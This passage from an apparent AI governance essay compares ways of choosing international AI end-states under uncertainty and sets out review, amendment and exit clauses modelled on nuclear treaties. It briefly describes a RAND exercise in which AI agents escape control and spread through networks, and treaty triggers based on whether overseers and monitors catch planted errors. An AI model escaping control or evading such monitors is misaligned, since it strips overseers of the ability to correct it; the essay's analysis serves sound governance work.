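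Plan A has no world regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others could see what it allowed. If they disliked something, they would "talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it", in the plan's words. Kokotajlo expects something closer to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, than to a treaty that requires little contact after signing. The comparison suits countries that distrust each other, but the wartime allies had a visible common enemy, and they fell out within a few years of defeating it.

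Slow drift away from the agreed limits would be particularly hard to handle. Suppose one country's regulator approves a training method that makes models slightly better and slightly harder to monitor. Other countries object, but their companies copy the method anyway, and nothing bad happens. A year later another regulator approves something similar. No single step would justify destroying most of the world's compute, and every government knows it. The Consortium would need smaller penalties as well, such as switching off a tenth of a country's new chips for a month.

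## Comparing candidates when probabilities cannot be agreed

Plan A looks excellent on its authors' estimates and much worse on those of someone who expects a race to end well. More debate might not resolve the disagreement. In a forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute gave specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) incentives to persuade one another about threats to humanity. After months of argument, the specialists still put the risk of extinction from AI much higher than the superforecasters did, as Convergence Analysis recounts in its guide to scenario planning. American and Chinese officials would also have reasons to skew their estimates, so they need a way to compare end-states that doesn't start from agreed probabilities.

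### Robust decision making

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), written for RAND, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out a method for comparing candidates when probabilities cannot be agreed. They thought any single forecast of the distant future was almost certain to be wrong. In 1893, for example, the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe life in the 1990s. One foresaw that businesses would communicate by electric transmission, another expected three hours to count as a long day's work, and nobody at the time could tell which to believe.

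Robust decision making looks for a choice that would turn out reasonably well across many futures, without trying to predict which one will happen. Analysts proceed as follows:

1. They list the uncertainties that nobody controls, the actions available, the measures by which different people would judge success, and the ways in which actions might lead to results.
2. They use a computer model to generate hundreds or even millions of scenarios, each combining one guess about the world with one choice of action.
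3. They run every option through all the scenarios and compare it with the best alternative in each.
4. They search for the conditions under which the most promising option does badly.
5. They revise the option to cope with those conditions and run it again, until they are willing to risk the failures that remain.

Lempert and colleagues tried this on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century, with a group of RAND experts standing in for the public. Their four measures of success differed in whose welfare they included and whether they included the environment. No policy with a fixed level of effort was robust. Setting ten-year environmental targets and adjusting the effort each year also had a bad worst case. Adding a safety valve, which relaxed the target when costs rose too far, produced a policy that did well on all four measures across a wide range of futures.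 They then asked the experts to invent surprises and tested the policy against those.

Lempert and colleagues would introduce probabilities late in the method, when only a few uncertainties still matter, and ask how much those probabilities would have to change to alter the decision. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, later warned that relying on predictions in a fast-changing world can be dangerous.

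*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* is a proposal on the forum LessWrong to apply the method to AI governance, where its author knew of nobody using it. Think tanks would adapt a model that generates tens of thousands of futures, and an algorithm would pick out the groups of futures in which a policy fails. The author compares this to the board game Othello. A player who plans a whole game around the opponent's most likely moves has to improvise after the first surprise. A player who instead tests a simple rule on a few billion games, such as keeping as many moves open as possible, learns that it works fairly well until the endgame and can prepare for that.

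AI policymakers would likewise choose signposts, meaning events that show a policy is about to stop working, and prepare a response to each. But governments and companies keep their most important AI work secret, so policymakers might not see a signpost until it was already time to act. Another worry is that think tanks sharing one model would make the same mistakes.

The model is the weakest part of the method. Programmers could represent each government and company as an agent that has its own aims and reacts to the others, but nobody has data on how a government behaves when its rival is about to build superintelligence. Lempert and colleagues advise including far-fetched scenarios, because leaving out one that matters does more harm than including an irrelevant one. But if the programmers never thought of AI systems acting on their own, every run would miss that danger.

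Planners can also reason this way without a computer. Frelinger and Mueller chose resilience because they wanted a strategy that leaves leaders as many options as possible and avoids disaster whatever course AGI takes.

### Scenarios built from parameters

Parameter-based planning starts from features of the world that would change the right strategy, such as how soon transformative AI arrives, and combines their possible values into scenarios. In a small example, Convergence Analysis combines three timelines from the economist Anton Korinek (AGI in about five years, in about twenty, or not in any foreseeable future) with Anthropic's three levels of difficulty for technical safety. This gives nine scenarios, few enough for a person to think through one by one.

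Considering parameters together can change the conclusion. Most people who worry about AI would rather have twenty years to prepare than five, but if alignment turns out to be easy, they might prefer five because the benefits would come sooner.

The number of scenarios grows very quickly as factors are added. Hua and Belfield, who studied whether the EU could enforce its competition law as AI develops, chose factors that combine into 486 scenarios. That was too many to work through, so they mostly judged the law against one factor at a time and missed the effects of combining them. Kilian and colleagues chose 14 parameters, which give 15,116,544 scenarios, or almost 29 years of work for an analyst who spent one minute on each.

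Kilian and colleagues instead surveyed experts about each parameter and used a computer to cluster the answers. This produced four scenarios, called "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence". Convergence Analysis points out that these are only as good a guide to the future as the experts' forecasts. Shortening the list this way therefore relies on the disputed forecasts that the method was meant to avoid.

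### Scenarios written as stories

The AI Futures Project takes a different approach, which it calls scenario scrutiny and used to write *AI 2040*. At each step of the story, the writers ask what every actor would do next, so they can't write that China "joins the agreement" without deciding what China's leaders wanted and what they got.

Writing this way can expose a plan's weak points to the people who wrote it, as the dispute over inspectors did for Plan C. The detail also helps critics. Davidson could do his "dry tinder" calculation, for example, only because Plan A gives figures for compute.

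A story follows only one path, however. If it has twenty steps, and each is 90 per cent likely given the steps before it, the whole story has about a 12 per cent chance of coming true. Psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed story more probable than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less probable. The writers also decide when their characters behave sensibly. It would help to have an opponent of the policy write a second story from the same starting point, preferably with a Chinese strategist writing Beijing's moves.

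### Scenarios played as games

In a simulation game, other people choose the opponents' moves, so a planner can't decide how those opponents will behave. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams played governments and two played technology companies. Each turn, a team chose two policy moves and divided its research effort between projects, in secret if it wished. A facilitator then resolved all the moves at once. The teams were racing towards AI that would transform society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did, and a dice roll usually helped decide whether the final system was safe.

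Several teams often finished on the same turn. Companies lectured governments about safety and then neglected it themselves. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the final system a chance to delay for safety, but no team accepted. Governments that fell behind often used force to stop the leader. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan and seized its chip factories.

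Good endings almost always required coordination. Agreements that players drafted in the closing minutes usually failed. Players had the best chances when they built trust early and insisted on strict verification. The three facilitators came to believe that a promise to respect each state's autonomy was essential, because a government that expected to lose everything would attack. Though committed to Western values, they became more willing to accept a Chinese victory under such a promise.

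These findings rest on the impressions of three people who helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. The rules also let companies race ahead unless governments intervened, so racing was the expected result. Most players were young, educated Europeans and North Americans, who were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. The games therefore can't show how often a race would end in war. Real companies may also be more willing to delay than the teams were, since OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September. But no company has yet had to choose between a pause and a lasting lead over every rival.

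RAND's more recent exercises are shorter and concentrate on a single crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs in which participants played senior American officials after a huge cyberattack. The officials at first didn't know who was responsible. About a week later in game time, they learned that AI agents had escaped control and were spreading through the world's networks. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A second report with the same title (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 participants dealt with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.

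According to Girven, one of Shenk's co-authors, RAND has run its exercises 52 times, using nine scenarios, to improve preparedness rather than to make predictions. The exercises can reveal where an end-state would fail, but they don't compare end-states. For example, Plan A's threat to destroy compute would require leaders to decide who had broken the rules, the question on which participants in the cyberattack exercise were most divided.

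### MIRI's ratings

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher of MIRI rated four strategies as low, medium or high on four risks. They used no model or game, and based the ratings mainly on their own descriptions of each strategy.

| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | low | low | low | medium |
| US National Project | high | low | high | high |
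| Light-Touch (little regulation) | high | high | medium | medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | medium | low | high | medium |

The halt is at least as safe as every other strategy on all four risks. Anyone who accepts the ratings and cares only about these risks should therefore prefer it, however they weigh war against tyranny or extinction.

Barnett and Scher expect others to dispute their assumptions that alignment is hard, that defences will often fail against AI-assisted attacks, that both governments will come to take superintelligence seriously, and that a halt is politically and technically possible. Aschenbrenner, who is more hopeful about alignment, would probably lower the national project's rating for loss of control. Buterin would lower the rating for misuse under light regulation, and Hendrycks and colleagues would lower the rating for war under threats of sabotage. But the halt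 already has the lowest rating in those columns, so none of these changes would put another strategy ahead of it.

Critics can make a stronger case by questioning the halt's own ratings, which assume that the halt holds. According to Plan A, a long halt would probably break down. Suppose that a low rating means a 5 per cent risk, medium 20 per cent and high 50 per cent. If the halt has a 30 per cent chance of collapsing into an unregulated race, its risk of loss of control is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 50, or 18.5 per cent, which is close to medium. Critics can also add a column for lost benefits, which would matter a great deal to Amodei. Barnett and Scher list slow benefits as a drawback of the halt but don't rate them as a risk.

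### A worked comparison

Scores make such disagreements easier to locate, even when nobody can measure the scores. The scores in the next table are invented to show how different decision rules work. A score of 0 stands for extinction or permanent tyranny, and 100 for the best future anyone could reasonably expect. The four scenarios differ in whether alignment is hard or easy and whether verification works, meaning that inspectors reliably catch cheating.

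| Option | Hard, verification works | Hard, verification fails | Easy, verification works | Easy, verification fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National dominance | 25 | 20 | 60 | 55 |
| Verified limits | 80 | 25 | 85 | 40 |
| Prohibition | 70 | 30 | 45 | 35 |
| Open competition | 10 | 10 | 80 | 80 |

Open competition does well if alignment is easy and terribly if it is hard, with or without inspection. Verified limits depend heavily on inspection. Prohibition is the safest choice in the worst case, but it gives up many of the benefits if alignment is easy.

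The next table applies four rules to these scores. An option's regret in a scenario is the gap between its score and the best score there. If alignment is easy and verification fails, for example, open competition scores 80 and verified limits 40, so verified limits have a regret of 40. The last column weights the scenarios, in the order above, at 10, 20, 20 and 50 per cent. These weights fit someone who thinks alignment is probably easy and verification will probably fail.

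| Option | Average with equal weights | Worst score | Largest regret | Average with weights of 10, 20, 20 and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National dominance | 40 | 20 | 55 | 46 |
| Verified limits | **57.5** | 25 | **40** | 50 |
| Prohibition | 45 | **30** | 45 | 39.5 |
| Open competition | 45 | 10 | 70 | **59** |

The best result in each column is in bold. Verified limits do best on equal weights and on regret, prohibition does best on the worst case, and open competition does best with the unequal weights, so three officials could accept every score in the first table and still recommend three different end-states.

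### What each rule assumes

Equal weights rest on the idea that people with no reason to think one scenario likelier than another should treat them all alike. But the result then depends on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. Suppose the analyst splits easy alignment into three cases, in which today's methods are enough, people find better ones within a few years, or AI systems find them. There are now eight scenarios, six of them easy, and with the same scores open competition beats verified limits by 62.5 to 60, even though the analyst has learned nothing new about the world.

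The worst-case rule, associated with the statistician Abraham Wald, suits someone who expects an adversary to pick the scenario. That expectation has some basis here, since a government that wants to cheat will try to make verification fail. The rule also needs less information, because people only have to rank the outcomes. But it ignores everything except each option's lowest score. Prohibition wins because it scores 5 points higher than verified limits when alignment is hard and verification fails. The rule gives no weight to the 40 points by which verified limits lead when alignment is easy and verification works.

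Adding a single far-fetched scenario can also reverse the result. If the scenarios included a pandemic that only advanced AI could have stopped, in which prohibition scored 5 and every other option at least 30, verified limits would have the highest worst-case score.

Another statistician, L. J. Savage, proposed minimising the largest regret, a rule that may appeal to officials who will have to defend their choice afterwards. Lempert and colleagues drew on it for their own idea of robustness, but they note that Savage meant it for cases in which everyone is sure that some option's largest loss would be acceptably small. That condition does not hold here, because a regret of 40 is not small on a scale that starts at extinction.

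The result of the regret rule can also depend on differences in scores that today's evidence could hardly detect. If verified limits scored 30 instead of 40 when alignment is easy and verification fails, their largest regret would rise to 50, and prohibition would win with a largest regret of 45.

The rule has a stranger fault, which appears if the parties keep the 30 but remove open competition from the list. The rule would not have selected open competition, whose largest regret is 70. But removing it lowers the best score from 80 to 55 in the case where alignment is easy and verification fails. The largest regret of verified limits then falls to 25, while prohibition's is 40, so verified limits win again. A negotiator could therefore change the winner by adding or removing an option that would not itself win.

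Lempert and colleagues describe further problems when groups use the rule. An eccentric's view counts as much as one that thousands share, and participants can steer the result by lying about which futures they take seriously. They propose having the group revise the options together and making clear when the chosen option would fail.

In the worked example, verified limits do worst when verification fails. The parties could add blind tests, in which each country hides some chips for the other's inspectors to find, and agree to stop making advanced chips if the inspectors keep missing the hidden ones. Suppose the new version scores 75, 30, 80 and 45, which is a little worse than before when verification works and a little better when it doesn't. Its average is still 57.5, its worst score now equals prohibition's, and its largest regret falls to 35. With the unequal weights, it still loses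 to open competition, by 52 to 59. Its supporters should say that they are betting against easy alignment combined with failed verification.

Some leaders don't want a robust option. Lempert and colleagues mention entrepreneurs and leaders of aggrieved nations, who may care more about a few scenarios with huge gains than about the many in which little changes. A government that expects to lose the AI race might think this way and reject a cautious bargain that its rival considers fair.

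### Why some people would state probabilities anyway

People who favour probabilities reply that nobody avoids using them. Savage himself argued that a consistent person acts as if they had probabilities, whether or not they state them. In the original table, prohibition beats verified limits by 5 points when alignment is hard and verification fails, and trails by 10, 40 and 5 points in the other scenarios. Its expected score is higher only for someone who is more than 50 per cent sure that alignment is hard and verification will fail. An official who chooses prohibition over verified limits because of the worst case is acting like a person with that belief, and colleagues could fairly ask whether the official holds it.

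The same reasoning rules out national dominance. The average scores of prohibition and open competition are 40, 20, 62.5 and 57.5 across the four scenarios, at least as high as the score for national dominance in every one. So whatever probabilities someone assigns, at least one of those two options will have an expected score at least as high as that of national dominance. Supporters of national dominance would have to dispute the scores. They might argue that a secret lead is worth much more than 20 when alignment is hard and nobody can verify anything.

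Probabilities also reduce a broad disagreement to a disagreement about a few numbers. The table shows how likely hard alignment has to be before verified limits do better on average than open competition, assuming that the difficulty of alignment and the success of verification are independent.

| Chance that verification works | Chance of hard alignment needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 73% |
| 25% | 50% |
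| 50% | 29% |
| 75% | 10% |
| 90% | any |

Suppose two officials both give verification a 50 per cent chance of working, but one puts the chance that alignment is hard at 40 per cent and the other at 80. They disagree sharply about the future, but both should choose verified limits. This is close to what Lempert and colleagues recommend for the end of an analysis. The two schools differ mainly over when to introduce probabilities and how much to trust them.

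There are reasons to distrust probability estimates. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, the forecasting site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance, according to an analysis that Convergence Analysis cites. Lifland and Kokotajlo publish their estimates for Plan A so that others can challenge them, but a government may give an estimate as a bargaining position. Beijing, for example, has little reason to tell Washington its true estimate of the chance that verification will work.

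### Cluelessness

The philosopher Hilary Greaves raised a more basic worry in *Cluelessness* (2016), that every action has remote effects nobody can foresee. Helping someone across a road may delay a driver, change which children are later born, and so alter the next thousand years. Greaves thinks this kind of ignorance is harmless. There is no more reason to expect good remote effects from helping than from walking past, so the possibilities cancel out.

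Hilary Greaves is troubled by what she calls complex cluelessness, in which there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Giving away bed nets prevents malaria deaths, for example, but it also affects population growth, which could do great good or great harm. Verified limits on AI present a similar difficulty. They give researchers time to work on alignment, but they may also let compute build up, which would make a broken deal far more dangerous. Both effects could be large, and there is no clear reason to expect them to cancel out.

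An official in this position can use ranges instead of single probabilities. Suppose the official can say only that the chance of hard alignment is between 20 and 80 per cent, and that the chance of verification working is between 20 and 70 per cent. With the original scores, and treating the two as independent, verified limits could score anywhere from 20 points below open competition to 41 points above it, so the official can't rank those two options. Verified limits beat prohibition throughout the range, by between 1 and 25 points, but because the scores are guesses, the margin at the lower end is too thin to rely on.

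Leaving things as they are does not avoid cluelessness, because letting companies compete also has remote effects that nobody can weigh. The official can still look for steps that would narrow the ranges of plausible probabilities. If trial inspections raised the lowest plausible chance of verification working from 20 to 62 per cent, verified limits would be better than open competition at every point in the range.

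## Building in review, amendment and exit

Trial inspections can narrow the range of plausible probabilities, but that helps only if the parties can act on what they learn. An end-state chosen under deep uncertainty probably rests on at least one mistaken belief, perhaps about how hard alignment is or how small a secret project inspectors can find. If the agreement provides no way to correct the mistake, a government that discovers it must either accept it or break the agreement. The parties therefore need to agree at the start when they will review the arrangement, who may amend it and how a member may leave.

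### What the ability to switch is worth

Option value is the extra worth that a choice has because it leaves other choices open. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that it matters for irreversible decisions, such as building on wild land, even to someone who is indifferent to risk.

Suppose two governments are choosing AI rules for two decades. Alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and they will learn which after ten years. Tight limits are worth 10 per decade if alignment is hard and 4 if it is easy. Loose rules are worth 2 per decade if alignment is hard and 12 if it is easy, but nobody can tighten them later because stolen weights and published methods will have spread. A review clause reduces the value by 1 in the first decade because companies invest less when the rules may change.

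| Rules | First decade | Second decade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight limits, fixed | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Loose rules | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Tight limits with a review | 6 | 11 | 17 |

After ten years under the reviewable treaty, the governments can keep the limits if alignment is hard, which scores 10, or loosen them if it is easy, which scores 12. At even odds, that averages 11. The review clause lowers the first decade's score by 1 but raises the second's by 4. The governments don't need to agree on even odds, because the reviewable treaty has the highest total for anyone who puts the chance of hard alignment between about 38 and 87 per cent.

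The advantage depends on two further things. One is whether the governments will learn the answer and agree to act on it. If the chance of that is below 25 per cent, the clause isn't worth its cost. The other is whether the clause makes the treaty fragile. If a broken treaty is worth nothing in the second decade, and the review gives it more than about a 27 per cent chance of breaking down, the fixed limits are better. (The cost of switching matters as well, which is why Davidson and Plan A's authors disagree over whether to scale hardware or software first.)

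### Building capacity before making rules

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI apply this reasoning to national governments. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while spending almost without limit on the ability to regulate later. They assume that transformative AI could arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. They also assume that its military uses will eventually force governments to oversee it, and that building the institutions to do so takes years.

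Most of their measures give governments information or staff. Companies would report safety results privately to an agency and publish less sensitive material, and auditors would check both. The law would protect employees who disclose dangers. Governments would fund their testing bodies, hire experts before they are needed and set voluntary security standards for AI companies. The burden could be light. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later dropped would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

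Winter and Bullock also want rules that officials can update. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. Had he signed it, the definition would have been out of date within months, because the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model behind its R1 system. Changing the $100 million threshold would have taken a new law. But they think legislators probably added the threshold to reassure small companies, so part of its value was that no official could easily change it.

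They leave out wider emergency powers because, although these would give a government more options, officials could use them to threaten others and concentrate power. Their example is the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which officials appeared to use wartime authorities to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation.

The most serious objection is that waiting can close options. Winter and Bullock use this point against people who would postpone building capacity until the danger is obvious. Critics can also use it against Winter and Bullock, because companies may release the weights of dangerous models or become too powerful to regulate while governments collect reports. Suppose each year of waiting carries a 10 per cent chance that restriction becomes impossible, a government has a 30 per cent chance of needing it, and being unable to restrict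 when needed would mean a loss of 100. The expected loss from a year's delay is 3, so waiting makes sense only if another year of benefits and evidence is worth more than that. If good security cut the 10 per cent chance to 1 per cent, the expected loss would be 0.3.

Security for model weights therefore matters more than anything else on their list, and a voluntary standard looks too weak for it. MIRI's Off Switch would keep more options open because it includes the means to stop dangerous work as well as to learn about it. Winter and Bullock answer that strict rules are hard to undo, that AI research would continue in authoritarian states, and that their own measures have a better chance of becoming law. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) accepts that people who are confident in strict rules will think these measures don't go far enough, but he expects those people to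 prefer them to the status quo. One of his readers added that the US Supreme Court had just let presidents dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, which makes a stable expert staff harder to build. Another thought the hard part was deciding when to use the option.

### Agreeing on the signs in advance

Winter and Bullock suggest if-then rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs. Adaptive policy pathways extend this idea to a sequence of decisions. Marjolijn Haasnoot and other Dutch water researchers set out the method in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013). Planners work out the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its goal, identify which measures could replace it, and watch for signs that those conditions are approaching. British officials planned London's flood defences in much the same way. If the sea rises faster than they expected,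 they will bring forward the decision on a new Thames barrier.

A sign has to appear early enough for the next measure to be ready. In the earlier example, a decisive project needs 100,000 chips today and inspectors reliably find only sites with more than 5,000. Suppose a new inspection system takes two years to negotiate and install. If the number of chips needed halves every year, governments must begin work when the number reaches 20,000, after about 2.3 years. If it falls by 20 per cent a year, they can wait until it reaches about 7,800, after more than eleven years. Officials should therefore recalculate the trigger from the latest rate of progress instead of writing one number or date into a treaty.

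A treaty on AI limits might contain triggers like these:

| Sign | Agreed change |
|---|---|
| inspectors miss more than one in twenty of the chips hidden for blind tests | factories stop making advanced chips until inspectors improve |
| human overseers start to miss planted errors | the ceiling on capabilities stops rising |
| monitors catch every planted error for two years, and outside scientists confirm it | the ceiling rises by one step |
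| another country reaches a set share of world compute | it gains inspectors, duties and a vote |

Triggers reduce the time a government spends deciding what to do, which was the weak step in catching a breakout. They still require some judgement, as the disagreement over Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold showed. Whoever supplies the evidence may have reason to shape it, so the parties who would lose if a trigger were met shouldn't be the only ones taking the measurements.

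### When stability becomes permanence

Review clauses work only if somebody can still use them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could make an institution last for millions of years. Dictatorships have ended because the ruler died, the successors wanted something else, officials defected, subjects rebelled or neighbours invaded. AI systems don't age, and their operators could store exact copies of a system that enforces a constitution, compare the copies regularly and replace any that had changed. If most of the world's economic and military power backed the institution, no outsider could overthrow it. The argument assumes that people have solved alignment, since otherwise the system might not follow the constitution.

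The change can be gradual. A regime with a 2 per cent chance of ending each year lasts fifty years on average. If AI removed nine tenths of that risk, the average would rise to five hundred years, and a mistake in the regime's design would last as long.

The tools that prevent a breakout could also make an agreement hard to leave or change, even if no one intends this. If chips stop working unless the member governments regularly approve them, no member can race in secret, but no member can leave without losing the use of its chips. A government could use the same controls against its opponents at home. Inspectors who can find any unauthorised project early can also find a group organising to change the rules.

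An end-state is meant to be partly permanent, because existential security requires the risk to stay low, and MacAskill's viatopia is supposed to be hard to overturn. A permanent ban on releasing model weights that let anyone make a pandemic would remove few options that people would later want, but giving particular governments or officials a permanent right to enforce the ban would remove many. Limits on dangerous acts could therefore stay in force unless the parties change them, while powers over people, such as surveillance and emergency authority, could expire unless the parties renew them. Hidden projects could exploit a lapse in surveillance, so the parties should vote on renewal well before the power expires.

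### Time limits and exits in four nuclear treaties

Four nuclear treaties let a member leave if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and no other party could overrule that decision.

| Treaty | Term | Notice to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970 | 25 years, then a decision on extension | 3 months | members made it indefinite in 1995 |
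| ABM Treaty on missile defences, 1972 | unlimited | 6 months | the United States left in 2002 |
| INF Treaty on medium-range missiles, 1987 | unlimited | 6 months | the United States left in 2019 |
| New START, in force from 2011 | 10 years, plus at most 5 | 3 months | it expired in 2026 without a successor |

The two time limits had opposite results. Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) required a majority of members to choose, after 25 years, between extending the treaty indefinitely and extending it for one or more further fixed periods (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Letting it lapse wasn't an option. Many developing countries feared that an indefinite treaty would let the nuclear powers keep their weapons for ever. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) recounts how Indonesia and South Africa tied the extension to stronger five-yearly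 reviews and a programme of disarmament steps. A Canadian ambassador called the aim "permanence with accountability". According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, perhaps a third of the members would not have accepted indefinite extension without these side decisions.

The members used this leverage once. Negotiators finished the test ban treaty that the programme called for, though it has never entered into force, and talks on a treaty to stop making bomb material never properly began. According to *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026), the reviews of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all failed, each deadlocked over a single regional issue. The treaty continues whether or not a review succeeds, so the nuclear powers lose little by ignoring a review. Experts quoted in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*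 (2026) thought the treaty had lost legitimacy. But it is still in force after 56 years, and a series of fixed terms would have given every discontented member another chance to end it.

New START shows the danger of a hard expiry date. The treaty text (U.S. Department of State, *New START*, 2010) allowed only one extension, of at most five years, and Washington and Moscow agreed to it two days before the treaty would have expired in 2021. Inspections had already stopped because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In 2023 Russia suspended its participation, a step the treaty did not provide for, while promising to respect its numerical limits.

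In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year, but Washington didn't reply (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*). After the treaty expired, Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, doubted that a further extension would have been legal and said that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense, given China's build-up (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026). His legal point was sound, but Putin's offer required only restraint from both sides, not an extension. The deadline was meant to make the two governments negotiate, but they ended up with no treaty. Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks in Shenzhen on 19 November, but negotiations on a successor have still not begun, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

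Separate agreements did better. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) notes that the United States and Russia still carry out several risk-reduction measures from the Cold War. An AI incident channel should likewise have its own agreement, so that it continues if a treaty on limits ends.

The treaties of unlimited duration each lasted about thirty years, twice as long as New START, and ended when one government changed its mind. President Bush gave notice of leaving the ABM Treaty in December 2001. When the withdrawal took effect, he said the treaty was designed for a world that no longer existed (Bush (2002), in *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*). Putin (2001), in *Russian President Vladimir Putin’s response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, called the decision a mistake but accepted that the treaty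 allowed it. He said it did not threaten Russia because Russian missiles could penetrate any defence. Russia abandoned START II, which had never taken effect, but stayed in the original START. The exit was calm because Russia could tolerate it. The harm came later, in 2018, when Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to the withdrawal.

The INF Treaty had a different flaw. It banned a whole class of missiles indefinitely, but its inspections ended in 2001 after only thirteen years. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The treaty had no penalty milder than ending it. The United States withdrew in August 2019 and tested a missile of the banned kind sixteen days later.

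The exit clauses gave warning of an exit, but none prevented one. In the earlier example of a breakout, the other parties needed three months to notice, one to decide and three to respond. If a government leaves openly, the others have nothing to detect, so they need only four months. Three months' notice is enough if the leaver then needs at least a month to build a dangerous system, but too short if it needs only two weeks, as Davidson's figures for 2033 suggest. Six months would be enough in either case, provided that the limits and inspections stay in force until the notice period ends.

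North Korea's use of the NPT's exit clause was more troubling. It built up its plutonium production while it was a member, announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended the withdrawal, revived it in 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006. A member of an AI agreement could similarly learn from shared research and then leave.

### Who should hold the power to amend

An amendment to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needs a majority of all members, including every nuclear-weapon state and every member on the International Atomic Energy Agency's board, so each of the five recognised nuclear powers has a veto. The treaty also defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a device before 1967. India first tested one in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons, and it has never joined. An AI treaty that gave special rights to the countries that were ahead when it took effect might keep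 out the next power in the same way.

Governments seem willing to give up the veto when a change is narrow and technical. Under the Montreal Protocol, two thirds of the members can speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already controls, if they include most rich and most developing countries. The change then binds every member. Adding a new chemical requires each country to ratify the change. New START had a joint commission that could alter technical procedures without a formal amendment, as long as the changes didn't affect the parties' main rights. If a new kind of weapon appeared, however, a party could only raise it in the commission, which had no duty to settle the matter. New kinds of AI model appear every few months, so a similar commission for AI would need a deadline for deciding on each one and a rule that nobody uses it until the commission decides.

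Different changes can require different majorities. If two large members can tighten a limit for six months but only a broad majority can loosen it, mistakes will mostly be on the side of caution, which is less harmful when a loosening can't be undone. A government that benefits from the limits could abuse this rule, so each emergency tightening should expire unless a wider vote confirms it. Steps that nobody can undo, such as Plan A's handover of institutions to AI systems, should require the largest majority and the longest delay. During the delay, legislatures and outside scientists could study the proposal using advisers that don't come from the developer whose AI would benefit. Rost's concern applies here too, because the right to amend is of little use to people who can no longer judge how the arrangement is working.

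### The clauses

| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Review | on fixed dates and whenever a trigger is met, with the inspectors' data open to every member |
| Default | limits on dangerous acts continue if talks fail, and powers over people lapse |
| Inspection | lasts as long as the limits, with an agreed response if a member suspends it |
| Adjustment | a technical commission can change thresholds and definitions within set bounds, by a deadline |
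| Amendment | tightening is quick and temporary, loosening is slow, and irreversible steps are slowest |
| Breach | penalties start small, such as switching off a tenth of the offender's new chips |
| Joining | new AI powers gain votes by a rule that names no countries or dates |
| Exit | six months' notice, continued inspection, the return of shared chips and deletion of shared models, and a joint plan for restarting |

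Members could check compliance with most of these terms, but not whether a government had deleted shared models, because it could always keep a copy. It would be safer to run shared models only at sites that several members guard.

The default clause, which sets what happens if an agreement expires without a successor, is the hardest to negotiate because it determines who gains from a deadlock. Suppose a ten-year freeze on compute between the United States and China ends without a successor. If the freeze lapses, the race resumes with better chips. If it continues unchanged, Washington keeps its larger share and has little reason to bargain. Alternatively, the freeze could continue with both countries' ceilings falling by 5 per cent a year until they agree. Their relative positions would stay the same, but both would lose some capacity every year, and after ten years each would have about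 60 per cent of its original ceiling. Very low limits make a breakout easier, so the decline would have to stop, perhaps at half the original ceiling, after about thirteen and a half years.
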